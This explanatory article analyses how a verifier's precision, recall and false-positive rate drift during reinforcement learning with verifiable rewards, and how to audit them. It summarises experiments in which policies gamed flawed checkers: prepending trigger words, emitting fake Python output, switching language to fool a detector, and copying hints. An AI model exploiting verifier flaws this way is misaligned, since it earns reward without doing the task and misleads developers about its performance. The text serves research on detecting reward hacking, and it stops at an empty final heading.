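# How a Verifier's Error Rates Change During Reinforcement Learning, and How to Track Them

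## What verifier precision and recall measure

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using rewards set by an automatic check on each answer. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where the check can use an answer key or a set of tests. The program or model that checks the answers is called the verifier. The model being trained is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over the answers it might give to each prompt.

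Verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. To measure how often, a developer samples outputs, obtains a reference label for each (the best available judgement of correctness, independent of the verifier) and compares the labels with the verifier's verdicts. Developers usually do this audit once, before training, on answers from the starting model, but training then changes the answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and note that almost all the error rates they compile come from fixed sets of outputs. Whether such rates still hold a few hundred updates later depends on what they measure.

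### The training loop

Training repeats a short cycle. The policy receives a prompt and produces several answers to it, known as rollouts. Group sizes vary: Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, sampled eight rollouts per prompt, while the *DeepSeekMath* (2024) runs used sixty-four. The verifier gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The training algorithm then compares the rollouts with one another. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It assigns every rollout an advantage:

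advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An update to the model's parameters makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. The developer periodically saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint.

Suppose the verifier accepts two rollouts out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. These values depend only on the verifier's verdicts, so an accepted wrong answer gets the same advantage as an accepted right one, and a rejected right answer gets the same negative advantage as a rejected wrong one. If all eight rollouts receive the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

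### Kinds of verifier

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a rollout, normalises the notation and compares the result with an answer key. It typically errs by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the key was π/4 and the matcher rejected 45°. On mathematics data, the three matchers they tested were right about 99% of the time or more when they accepted an answer. One exception is a matcher with a relative numeric tolerance, described by Xin (2026) in *Where the Verifier Fails*. It accepted every off-by-one answer once the number in the key reached 10,000, so 10,001 passed for 10,000.

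Unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, tend to fail in the other direction, passing a wrong program whenever they omit the inputs on which it breaks. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and its extended version MBPP+ adds about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on the original MBPP tests and stresses that the tests' errors are persistent, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests on every rollout.

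When a program can't do the comparison, developers use a second language model as a judge and usually give it a reference answer. A model judge handles unusual notation better but often accepts responses it should reject. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. They also report that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a model judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, while a rule-based checker produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives.

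Rubric judges extend the method to open-ended questions in fields such as medicine. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a weighted list, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it judges to be met. The typical mistake is to credit a criterion that the answer meets only in part. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In the largest group, 32.9%, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied one. Because the reward is a fraction, error rates for rubric judges normally count verdicts on single criteria instead of whole answers.

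### The four outcomes

Comparing the truth with the verdict gives four possible outcomes. Take an invented sample of 1,000 answers, 200 of them correct:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Wrong answer | 40 (false positives) | 760 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these cells:

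- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts: 180 of 200, or 0.90.
- The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts: 40 of 800, or 0.05.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct: 180 of 220, or about 82%.
- The acceptance rate is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts: 22%. With rewards of 0 and 1 it equals the mean training reward.
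- The success rate is the share of all answers that are correct: 20%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier as a noisy channel with separate false-positive and false-negative rates. The false-negative rate is 1 minus recall.

Published figures with the same name do not always have the same denominator. Mahmoud and colleagues list 10.3% false positives, 6.8% false negatives and 82.9% agreement with their reference panel for GPT-4o-mini as a judge of medical rubrics. These add up to 100%, so the error figures are shares of all judgements. If the panel had found half of the criteria unmet, the false-positive rate would be 20.6%, twice the printed figure. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This is a share of rejections, so calculating recall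 also requires the number of correct answers that the verifier accepted. In the table above, the verifier rejects 10% of the correct answers, but only 2.6% of its rejections are mistaken.

Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate (here 0.85), often summarizes the two error rates in a single number. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows how J enters GRPO. The average reward is equal to recall for a correct answer and to the false-positive rate for a wrong one, so J is the difference between the two averages. GRPO divides that difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the paper's simplified model, wrong answers die out when J is positive and become more common when it is negative, and the policy drifts when J is zero. The paper adds that both rates may change in practice, in which case J gives the direction of learning only at that moment. J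 also doesn't show which error rate is larger, and Gupta and Joshi point to experiments in which false positives did more damage than false negatives at equal J.

### Precision and the success rate

J, recall and the false-positive rate do not contain the success rate. Precision does, and the reason is short. Consider the share of all answers that are both correct and accepted. It equals recall times the success rate, since recall is the accepted part of the correct answers. It also equals precision times the acceptance rate, since precision is the correct part of the accepted answers. Setting the two products equal gives

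precision = recall × success rate ÷ acceptance rate

where

acceptance rate = recall × success rate + false-positive rate × (1 − success rate)

Now hold recall at 0.90 and the false-positive rate at 0.05, and let only the success rate rise, as it should in a training run that works:

| Success rate | Acceptance rate | Precision | Correct answers among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 48.6% | 0.6% |
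| 20% | 22.0% | 81.8% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 73.0% | 98.6% | 29.6% |

As the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, precision rises from about 82% to about 99%, even though the verifier has not improved. Its rejections become much less reliable, and at a success rate of 80%, nearly three in ten rejected answers are correct. The mean reward can also be misleading. With these two rates, it overstates the success rate when fewer than a third of the answers are correct and understates it when more than a third are.

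*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured public unit tests on answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before any reinforcement learning. The tests had similar false-positive rates on two collections of contest problems, about 12% on TACO and 9% on CodeContests, but their precision was about 36% on TACO and 79% on CodeContests. These tests reject no correct program, so recall is 1, and the formula then implies that the model solved roughly 6% of its attempts on TACO and 25% on CodeContests. Most of the gap in precision comes from this lower solve rate on TACO, because precision there would still have been only about 43% if the TACO tests had matched the lower false-positive rate.

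### A verifier and a distribution of answers

Recall and the false-positive rate are also averages over answers, so they can change even when the verifier does not. For example, a matcher might accept every angle in radians and reject every angle in degrees. If the policy writes 10% of its correct answers in degrees, recall is 0.90. If that share rises to 30%, recall falls to 0.70.

Huang and colleagues found differences of this size using only Hugging Face's matcher and one answering model. Recall was 0.95 on the MATH problems, 0.88 on the harder Skywork-OR1 set and 0.47 on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. Recall also fell when the answers came from stronger models. The false-positive rate also varies with the model that produced the answers. Xu and colleagues found that a constraint checker for logic puzzles accepted about 65% of the wrong answers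 from Qwen3-4B and about 44% of those from the larger Qwen3-8B.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes this point formally. For each prompt, the set of answers the verifier accepts and the set of correct answers stay fixed throughout training. The probability that the policy's answer falls into either set depends on the policy's parameters, and so does the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Every measure in this section therefore describes a verifier on a particular distribution of answers. A recall of 0.95, for example, is incomplete unless it is reported with the model and prompts used to measure it.

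Statisticians distinguish two ways in which such a distribution can change. In covariate shift, the mix of prompts and answers changes, but whether a given answer is correct and whether the verifier accepts it stay the same. In label shift, the share of correct answers changes, but the mix of answers within the correct group and within the wrong group stays the same. For a policy, label shift would mean that all correct answers become more likely by one factor and all wrong answers less likely by another. Recall and the false-positive rate then stay constant, and precision follows the formula, as in the table of success rates above. A policy that changes its notation, or moves towards wrong answers that happen to pass, breaks this condition. A developer can reuse the two error rates from an old audit under label shift, but under covariate shift can generally reuse only the individual labels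 and verdicts and has to recompute the rates from them.

### Changes that do not come from the policy

Verifier error drift is the change in a verifier's precision, recall or false-positive rate caused by changes in the policy's answers. Other factors can also change these rates during a run.

A verifier's measured precision and recall depend partly on its own code. Xin ran two configurations of the same library, math-verify, on mathematically identical rewrites of reference answers. One configuration accepted 79.9% of them and the other 53.8%, and the two disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. Behaviour also differed between versions of the underlying parsing runtime. Xin therefore recommends reporting the verifier's identity, version, extraction configuration and runtime.

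A developer may also replace or retrain the verifier model. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative variant of GRPO that keeps training the reward model on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of historical data. Error rates measured before such a round describe the old verifier, not the one now in use.

The prompt set can change too, sometimes automatically. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps a prompt's group of rollouts only if at least one answer matches the key and at least one does not, so prompts enter and leave the training mix as the policy's results on them change. If a developer logs only the groups that are kept, this filter also distorts the logged acceptance rate, because the average excludes prompts on which all rollouts pass or all fail.

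Two easy controls help distinguish these causes from drift. Rerunning the current verifier on a stored set of old outputs reveals changes in the code or the judge, because the outputs haven't changed. A judge that samples its verdicts will sometimes give different verdicts on the same output, so the comparison needs a baseline disagreement rate, measured by running the verifier twice on the stored set at the start of training. Drawing audit samples from the same list of prompts at every checkpoint removes the effect of the filter.

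## Why the error rates move as the policy learns

Training changes a verifier's recall and false-positive rate by changing the answers they are averaged over. On each prompt, it makes accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Across prompts, it changes the share of accepted answers that comes from each prompt, and it carries habits learned on one prompt over to others. It can also produce answers that the starting policy almost never gave. All of these happen together in a real run, but they are easier to understand separately because they affect the error rates differently. The numbers in the worked examples are invented, and only the formulas come from the literature.

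### Selection among answers to one prompt

Many developers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the current policy's distribution lies from the starting policy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out which policy maximises this quantity when rewards are 0 or 1. Take the starting policy, multiply the probability of every accepted answer by e^(1/β), leave the rejected answers alone, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

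The factor is the same for every accepted answer, correct or not. Suppose that the starting policy answers one prompt with a success rate of 20%, and that the verifier's recall there is 0.90 and its false-positive rate 0.05. With β at about 0.33, the factor is 20:

| Kind of answer | Starting probability | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 0.18 | 3.60 | 0.695 |
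| Correct, rejected | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Wrong, accepted | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.154 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.147 |

The acceptance rate rises from 22% to 85% and the success rate from 20% to 70%. Precision stays at 82% because the numbers of correct and wrong accepted answers grow by the same factor. But the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 51%, and recall from 90% to 99%. Training removes most of the wrong answers that the verifier rejects, so about half of the remaining wrong answers pass. The error rates change even though the policy produces no new kinds of answer and the verifier's verdict on each answer stays the same.

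Selection multiplies the odds of acceptance within each group by the factor. Among wrong answers the odds go from 1:19 to 20:19, and among correct answers from 9:1 to 180:1. A low false-positive rate therefore has a long way to rise. Weaker and stronger selection give the following figures:

| Factor | KL divergence (nats) | Acceptance rate | Success rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
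|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0 | 22% | 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 59% | 49% | 98% | 21% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 85% | 70% | 99% | 51% | 82% |
| 100 | 1.32 | 97% | 79% | 99.9% | 84% | 82% |

As the factor grows without limit, the KL divergence approaches 1.51 nats and the false-positive rate approaches 100%. The success rate levels off at 82%, the starting precision, because this kind of selection can't remove wrong answers that pass.

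Under pure selection on one prompt, precision stays the same while the two error rates change, so a developer can safely reuse the old precision but not the old error rates. In the example, a developer who assumed label shift would instead hold the error rates constant and calculate precision from the success rate. The old error rates and a success rate of 70% give a precision of 98%, so the developer would expect 2% of accepted answers to be wrong, but the true share is 18%.

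Rewards between 0 and 1, such as rubric scores, follow the same rule with e^(reward/β) as the factor. If a perfect score brings a factor of 20, an answer that deserves 0.5 but receives 1 ends up with about 4.5 times the weight it should have. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect for learned reward models in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. They point out that a small average error on the starting policy's outputs does not by itself guarantee a good result after optimisation, because the exponential weighting can magnify mild errors where the reward is high.

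Actual training only approximates the ideal optimum. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a formula for GRPO that gives the optimal policy at each step from the reference policy, the previous policy and the previous policy's acceptance rate on the prompt. It proves that the acceptance rate settles above the reference model's. The paper calls the acceptance rate the probability of success, but the proof is about reward. If the verifier is imperfect, the proof guarantees that it will accept more answers but doesn't show that more answers will be correct.

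The assumption of equal factors fails more easily. Dymetman argues that a neural network often can't represent the ideal policy, which keeps all accepted answers in their original proportions, but can easily put nearly all probability on one accepted answer. In a toy model with 27 possible sequences, nine of them accepted, the optimiser put 97% of the probability on a single sequence when the KL penalty was weak. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to concentrate probability to the goal of maximising average reward itself. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure, and some recent training recipes drop the penalty altogether.

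If the policy concentrates on one accepted answer per prompt, precision on each prompt ends at either 0% or 100%, and the average over many prompts depends on which answers remain. The average would stay at 82% if each accepted answer's chance of remaining were proportional to its starting probability, but the training objective doesn't ensure this.

### The mix of prompts

Precision pooled across prompts can also fall while precision on each prompt stays constant. Suppose the developer samples two prompts equally often. On the easy one, the verifier accepts 60% of answers, and 95% of those are correct. On the hard one, it accepts 2%, and 20% of those are correct. If the policy gives 1,000 answers to each prompt, the verifier accepts 600 answers to the easy prompt, 570 of them correct, and 20 answers to the hard prompt, 4 of them correct. Pooled precision is 574 out of 620, or 93%.

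Later in training, the verifier accepts 95% of the answers to each prompt, and its precision on each is the same as before. Each prompt now contributes 950 accepted answers. On average, 902.5 of these are correct for the first prompt and 190 for the second, so pooled precision is 58%.

The hard prompt's share of accepted answers rises from about 3% at the start to half at the end. Moya and colleagues state the general rule that the pooled share of wrong answers among accepted ones weights each prompt by its acceptance rate. A prompt therefore has no effect on pooled precision until the verifier accepts an answer to it, however unreliable the verifier would be on that prompt.

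Ordinary selection is enough to start moving the error rates. With the factor of 20 from the earlier example, acceptance rises from 60% to 97% on the easy prompt and from 2% to 29% on the hard one, and pooled precision drops from 93% to 78%. Acceptance on the easy prompt can then rise by at most 3 more points, so most of the later growth in accepted answers comes from the hard prompt.

How common this pattern is depends on where the verifier errs. Xu and colleagues measured much lower precision for public unit tests on the problem collection that the model solved less often, which fits the example. But the example also assumes that precision on the hard prompt stays at 20%, as it would under pure selection. If the policy learns to solve the hard prompt correctly, precision there rises, and pooled precision may then recover or never fall.

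Pooled recall and the pooled false-positive rate are weighted averages over prompts, and the weights change as the policy learns. Recall weights each prompt by its number of correct answers, and the false-positive rate weights it by its number of wrong ones. As the policy masters the easy prompts, a growing share of its wrong answers comes from the hard ones, so the pooled false-positive rate moves towards the verifier's false-positive rate on hard prompts.

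### Habits that spread across prompts

A language model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so an update that makes one rollout more likely also changes the answers to other prompts, an effect the discussion so far has ignored. The features that rollouts have in common carry over best. Reinforcing a correct solution to one equation may help little with the next, but a confident closing sentence, a certain layout or a trick that satisfies weak tests can fit thousands of prompts. If the verifier accepts wrong answers with such a feature on many prompts, those acceptances push the parameters in a similar direction.

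The equal factor then no longer holds even within a single prompt. If the wrong accepted answers in the first example share a habit that gains an additional factor of 3 from training on other prompts, their weight goes from 0.80 to 2.40. Precision falls to 60% instead of staying at 82%, the false-positive rate reaches 76%, and the success rate is 53% instead of 70%. The acceptance rate is 88%, close to the 85% without the habit.

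A habit can spread without directly causing any of the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made an arithmetic verifier accept any answer that contained certain phrases. To explain which phrases spread, they define a phrase's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the rollouts that contain it, computed as usual but from each rollout's true correctness. A positive value means that rollouts with the phrase are correct more often than the rollouts they are compared with. Rare phrases with a positive value still spread, because the policy learned them along with correct behaviour, while rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear. A phrase that was frequent from the start could spread even if it was associated with wrong answers.

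How much a loophole spreads depends partly on how strongly it correlates with good answers, which has nothing to do with the verifier's flaw. It may spread at first because it usually appears in good answers, and only later appear more often in bad ones.

### Answers the starting policy almost never gave

Training with these rewards can only strengthen answers that the policy samples. In Rad and colleagues' model, a way of answering that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so the practical concern is answers that are too rare to appear in an audit. If the starting policy gives a certain wrong answer once in 100,000 attempts, an audit of 1,000 outputs will miss it about 99% of the time.

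At Dymetman's optimum, selection alone can multiply an accepted answer's probability by at most 1 divided by the starting acceptance rate. On a prompt with an acceptance rate of 22%, the limit is about 4.5, so an answer that began at 1 in 100,000 stays negligible. On a prompt where the verifier accepts only 1 answer in 1,000, the limit is 1,000. If the few accepted answers there are all wrong, wrong answers can come to make up almost all of the policy's output on that prompt. The errors most likely to surprise a developer are therefore on prompts that the starting policy almost always failed.

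GRPO's normalisation adds to this effect by giving especially strong reinforcement to a rare wrong answer that passes when the rest of its group fails. The only accepted rollout in a group of eight receives an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.73 each when two pass. In a group of sixty-four, the only accepted rollout receives +7.9.

The second route is through shared parameters. A trick that works on any prompt has far more chances to appear than an error tied to one question. If it occurs in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts and each update uses 4,000 rollouts, it appears about once every 25 updates. Each time the verifier accepts the trick, the update can make it more likely on all prompts. The limit for a single prompt then no longer applies, because that limit assumes that accepted answers keep their relative proportions.

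### Random errors and errors that depend on the answer

All of these processes require the verdict to depend on the answer's content, not just on whether it is correct. Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. With random errors, the verifier flips its verdict independently for each rollout, with a fixed probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the false-positive and false-negative rates stay constant throughout training. Systematic errors depend on the prompt and the content of the answer, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them, and the rates can change.

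An audit of single verdicts at the start can't tell the two apart. Suppose that one verifier makes random errors and another makes answer-dependent ones, both with recall 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 at a success rate of 20%. Under the random verifier, every correct answer earns 0.90 on average and every wrong one 0.05. With the same penalty as before, correct answers gain a factor of about 12.8 relative to wrong ones, and no wrong answer gains on any other:

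| | Start | After training, random errors | After training, answer-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 22% | 70% | 85% |
| Success rate | 20% | 76% | 70% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 51% |
| Precision | 82% | 98% | 82% |

Random errors produce exactly the label shift under which old error rates remain usable.

Rad and colleagues give the fullest account of training with random errors. They sort rollouts into recurring ways of solving a problem, some correct and some wrong, and treat these as competing types in a population. The result is a version of the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads when its fitness exceeds the population average. GRPO's advantage determines the fitness. In the simplest case, with one correct and one wrong type, let b be the total probability of wrong answers:

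rate of change of b = −η × (J ÷ σ) × b² × (1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is again recall minus the false-positive rate. Everything on the right is positive except the minus sign and possibly J, which is why the threshold lies at J = 0. Noise above the threshold only costs time. At J = 0.5, for example, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. When the group trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks and corrupted the rewards artificially, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as the equation predicts.

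The conclusion that noise changes the speed of learning but not its end point depends on the assumption that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, so that the reward doesn't favor any wrong answer over another. But with unit tests, wrong programs that fail only on inputs the tests omit earn 1 every time, while other wrong programs earn 0. The false-positive rate may average 0.05 across these two groups, but no individual program has a 5% chance of passing.

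In the selection example, J begins at 0.85, far above the threshold, and the equation with constant rates predicts that wrong answers will vanish. When errors depend on the answer, wrong answers never fall below 18% of the total. J drops to 0.48 at a factor of 20 and to 0.16 at a factor of 100, and approaches zero as the policy stops giving answers that the verifier rejects. The equation takes J as an input and does not predict how selection will change it. This limitation also appeared in the runs by Egashira and colleagues, where neither J nor the starting error rates reliably predicted how training ended.

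Some verifiers fall between the two cases. A model judge that samples its verdict might accept one wrong answer 60% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training responds to these averages, so the first answer becomes more common relative to the second, even though each verdict is partly random. Drift depends on whether acceptance rates differ among wrong answers, or among correct ones.

### When the wrong share of accepted answers grows

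Moya and colleagues analyse verifier errors that depend on the answer. They track the acceptance rate and the share of accepted answers that are wrong (1 minus precision). They model training as gradient flow, an idealisation in which the parameters move continuously along the exact gradient of the average acceptance rate.

Under gradient flow, the acceptance rate cannot fall, because its rate of change equals the squared length of the gradient. The objective contains only total acceptance, so the wrong share may rise, fall or stay the same. The guarantee about acceptance applies only to the average over prompts, so acceptance can still fall on individual prompts.

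The direction of the wrong share depends on how the parameters connect different kinds of answer. For correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers, let C, W and R be the gradients of the logarithm of each group's total probability. Each gradient points in the direction that raises its group's probability fastest. With q as the current wrong share, it grows exactly when

(W − C) · (C − R) + q × ‖W − C‖² > 0

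The first term compares two directions of change. It is positive when moving the policy from rejected towards correct answers also favours accepted wrong answers over correct ones. For instance, a policy might learn to present its results in the format the verifier expects, which turns some rejected answers into correct ones but may help answers with the right format and the wrong content even more. When the two directions oppose each other, the term is negative and can reduce the wrong share. The second term is never negative. It reflects what accepted wrong answers already contribute to the gradient, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same. Errors can therefore reinforce their own growth, but the directions also change during training, so growth at one step does not guarantee growth at the next.

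The success rate can rise even when a larger share of accepted answers is wrong. It falls only when the loss from that larger wrong share exceeds the gain from higher acceptance. If the verifier accepts 50% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, raising acceptance by one percentage point lowers the success rate only if the wrong share rises by more than about 1.6 points.

Moya and colleagues analyze the smallest possible case, a policy that chooses among three answers (one correct, one wrong but accepted, one rejected) with a separate adjustable score for each. Training makes the more likely of the two accepted answers even more likely relative to the other. If the starting probabilities are 18% correct, 4% wrong but accepted and 78% rejected, precision rises under their equations from 82% to about 94% by the time the acceptance rate reaches 85%. If the probabilities of the two accepted answers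 are swapped, precision falls from 18% to about 6%. Dymetman's optimum would have left precision unchanged in both cases, so the path that training takes matters as well as the reward.

The rule that the larger group wins does not carry over to richer policies, and the paper does not claim that it does. In one of its simulations, wrong answers began as 30% of accepted answers, but their share still increased, and correctness first improved and then declined. Correctness improved when the starting share was 10% and declined throughout when it was 50%.

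The analysis assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that the verifier, the correctness labels and the prompt distribution stay fixed. It also leaves out sampling noise, finite steps, adaptive optimisers, clipping and KL penalties. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the growth condition still holds among accepted answers, but the total number of correct answers also depends on the rejected ones.

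To test whether the effect also occurs in ordinary training, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, on replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the earlier digits wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on correct and copied answers in equal proportion. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. In the three-answer case, equal starting shares would have produced no change. The collapse probably happened because copying the hint is a single, simple behavior that the verifier accepts on every prompt, whereas answering correctly requires applying the rules each time. The experiment shows that such a collapse can happen in practice, but because it was designed to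 offer an easy loophole, it doesn't show how often.

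## What training runs show about errors that grow

Researchers saw rewards diverge from true performance well before language models became the usual policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a result from Atari games in which experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score under the frozen model kept rising while its true game score fell sharply.

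An Atari game computes its score automatically, so the comparison required no labeling. With a language model, someone has to label the policy's outputs during training. Few groups have done this, and they have reported different quantities. The most exact figures come from experiments in which the researchers deliberately introduced the verifier's errors.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems with exact answers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with an unflawed checker. Then they added one flaw at a time to the checker.

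Each step used 256 rollouts, four for each of 64 problems. The intact checker also scored all of them, so the error rates describe the same outputs that trained the policy. No problem came up twice, so memorised answers could not distort the figures. The false-positive estimate gets noisier as the policy improves, because it is measured only on wrong answers. A step contains about 205 wrong answers when 20% of rollouts are correct, but only about 26 when 90% are.

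One flaw was a tolerance that let the checker accept wrong answers within a fixed relative error of the true one. The sum above is 79.637, so with a 10% tolerance any answer from about 71.7 to 87.6 passed. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every rollout earned the same reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled. With the 10% tolerance, Qwen ended at 69% correct on new problems, against 86% with the intact checker. OLMo ended at 54%, against 94%.

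Both policies ended far more accurate than they started, even with a false-positive rate near 1. When a verifier accepts everything, its precision equals the policy's success rate, so precision ended at about 69% for Qwen and 54% for OLMo. The gain over the starting 20% overstates the improvement, at least for Qwen, because the untrained model already solves 53% of the problems at a lower sampling temperature, which favours its most likely answers.

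A different flaw made the checker accept any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it, and the reasoning that followed was mostly correct. Qwen's success rate ended at 64% and OLMo's at 54%. When the word was "python", the policy wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output. For the sum above, one such response gave −33.054. Qwen's success rate fell to 0.6% and OLMo's to 2.0%.

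The two rules were equally simple, but the words were associated with different behaviour. Over 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" solved 90% of the problems at least once, almost the same as the 91% for the intact checker. The model trained with "python" solved 4%.

To test this explanation, the group trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run per phrase. They first sampled 10,240 outputs from the starting model to measure how often each phrase occurred and its conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

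| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases were about equally common, but one run levelled off and the other collapsed into repeating the prompt. "Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but did no harm, because it was rarer and the policy stopped using it. A developer therefore needs to know both a phrase's frequency and its conditional advantage to anticipate the outcome, and measuring the conditional advantage requires reference labels.

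Every phrase in this experiment already appeared in at least 5% of outputs, so the results don't cover triggers too rare for an ordinary audit to find. The results also depend on the starting model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the base models had no effect on it. It did worse than the base models with the relative-error flaw. Training collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.0001, probably because the model could already produce nearly correct answers at the start.

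### A lower starting rate with a worse result

Egashira and colleagues also tested a one-sided tolerance, with the checker accepting near misses only above the true value or only below it. This checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the symmetric one, and its false-positive rate started lower. The rate still climbed to nearly 1, and the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

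The group suggests that a one-sided tolerance pushes the policy towards over- or underestimating. When the policy can't reliably produce the exact figure, its answers are most likely to fall within a symmetric tolerance if they centre on the true value. With a one-sided tolerance, they are more likely to pass if they centre slightly to the accepted side. The starting rate measures how many wrong answers pass, but not the direction in which they push the policy.

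### Errors that shrink or stay small

Planted false negatives had a much milder effect. In one version, the checker rejected correct answers that contained the code that opens a displayed equation, which these models often use. The policies stopped using it and then learned almost as well as with the intact checker, with Qwen reaching 85% and OLMo 93%. Under the reverse rule, which rejected correct answers without that code, both models reached 85%, but for OLMo this was about nine points below its result with the intact checker.

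The most extreme version of the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Its recall began near zero, then rose quickly as the models adapted. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. In both cases, training was slow at first but did not collapse. A developer who saw only the later recall would miss both the verifier's flaw and the odd behaviour it had caused.

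The policy can avoid being rejected this way only if it can change the feature that triggers the rejection. If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the policy gets no useful signal from that subject, and training on it stalls.

Some false positives also stayed limited. When the checker accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a set interval, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 in most runs but reached about 0.5 in some, mainly those with wide intervals. Intervals around 300 tokens were the easiest to exploit, probably because the policy's answers settle at about that length even when it trains with the intact checker.

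Training also depended on how reliably the "python" trigger worked. When it worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's success rate fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the trigger, and training was close to normal.

### Occasional use of a true verifier

The group then tested whether occasional correct rewards could rescue a run. When the intact checker scored every tenth step, the runs that had levelled off mostly recovered and were only delayed. For "python", the same schedule slowed the collapse, but preventing it required using the intact checker on every second step.

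In most of these runs, the flawed checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The policy had learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the flawed checker accepted everything and gave the policy no learning signal. The useful learning came from the steps with the intact checker. The false-positive rate is therefore equally alarming in a stalled run and a rescued one, but an audit that also tracks the success rate can distinguish them.

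In a run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts each, using correct labels on one step in ten requires 12,800 labels, and using them on one step in two requires 64,000. Labels for sums cost almost nothing because a computer can check the answers, but labels from doctors or mathematicians would be unaffordable on that scale.

The general pattern held with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B, which the group trained for 250 steps. In one run with a different algorithm, Dr. GRPO, the success rate levelled off under the relative-error flaw but began to decline slightly at about step 200, so a success rate that has levelled off can still change. All of these flaws were artificial, and the main experiments used one at a time, whereas real verifiers can have several flaws that interact and that depend on the prompt as well as the answer.

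### Wrong credit from rubric judges

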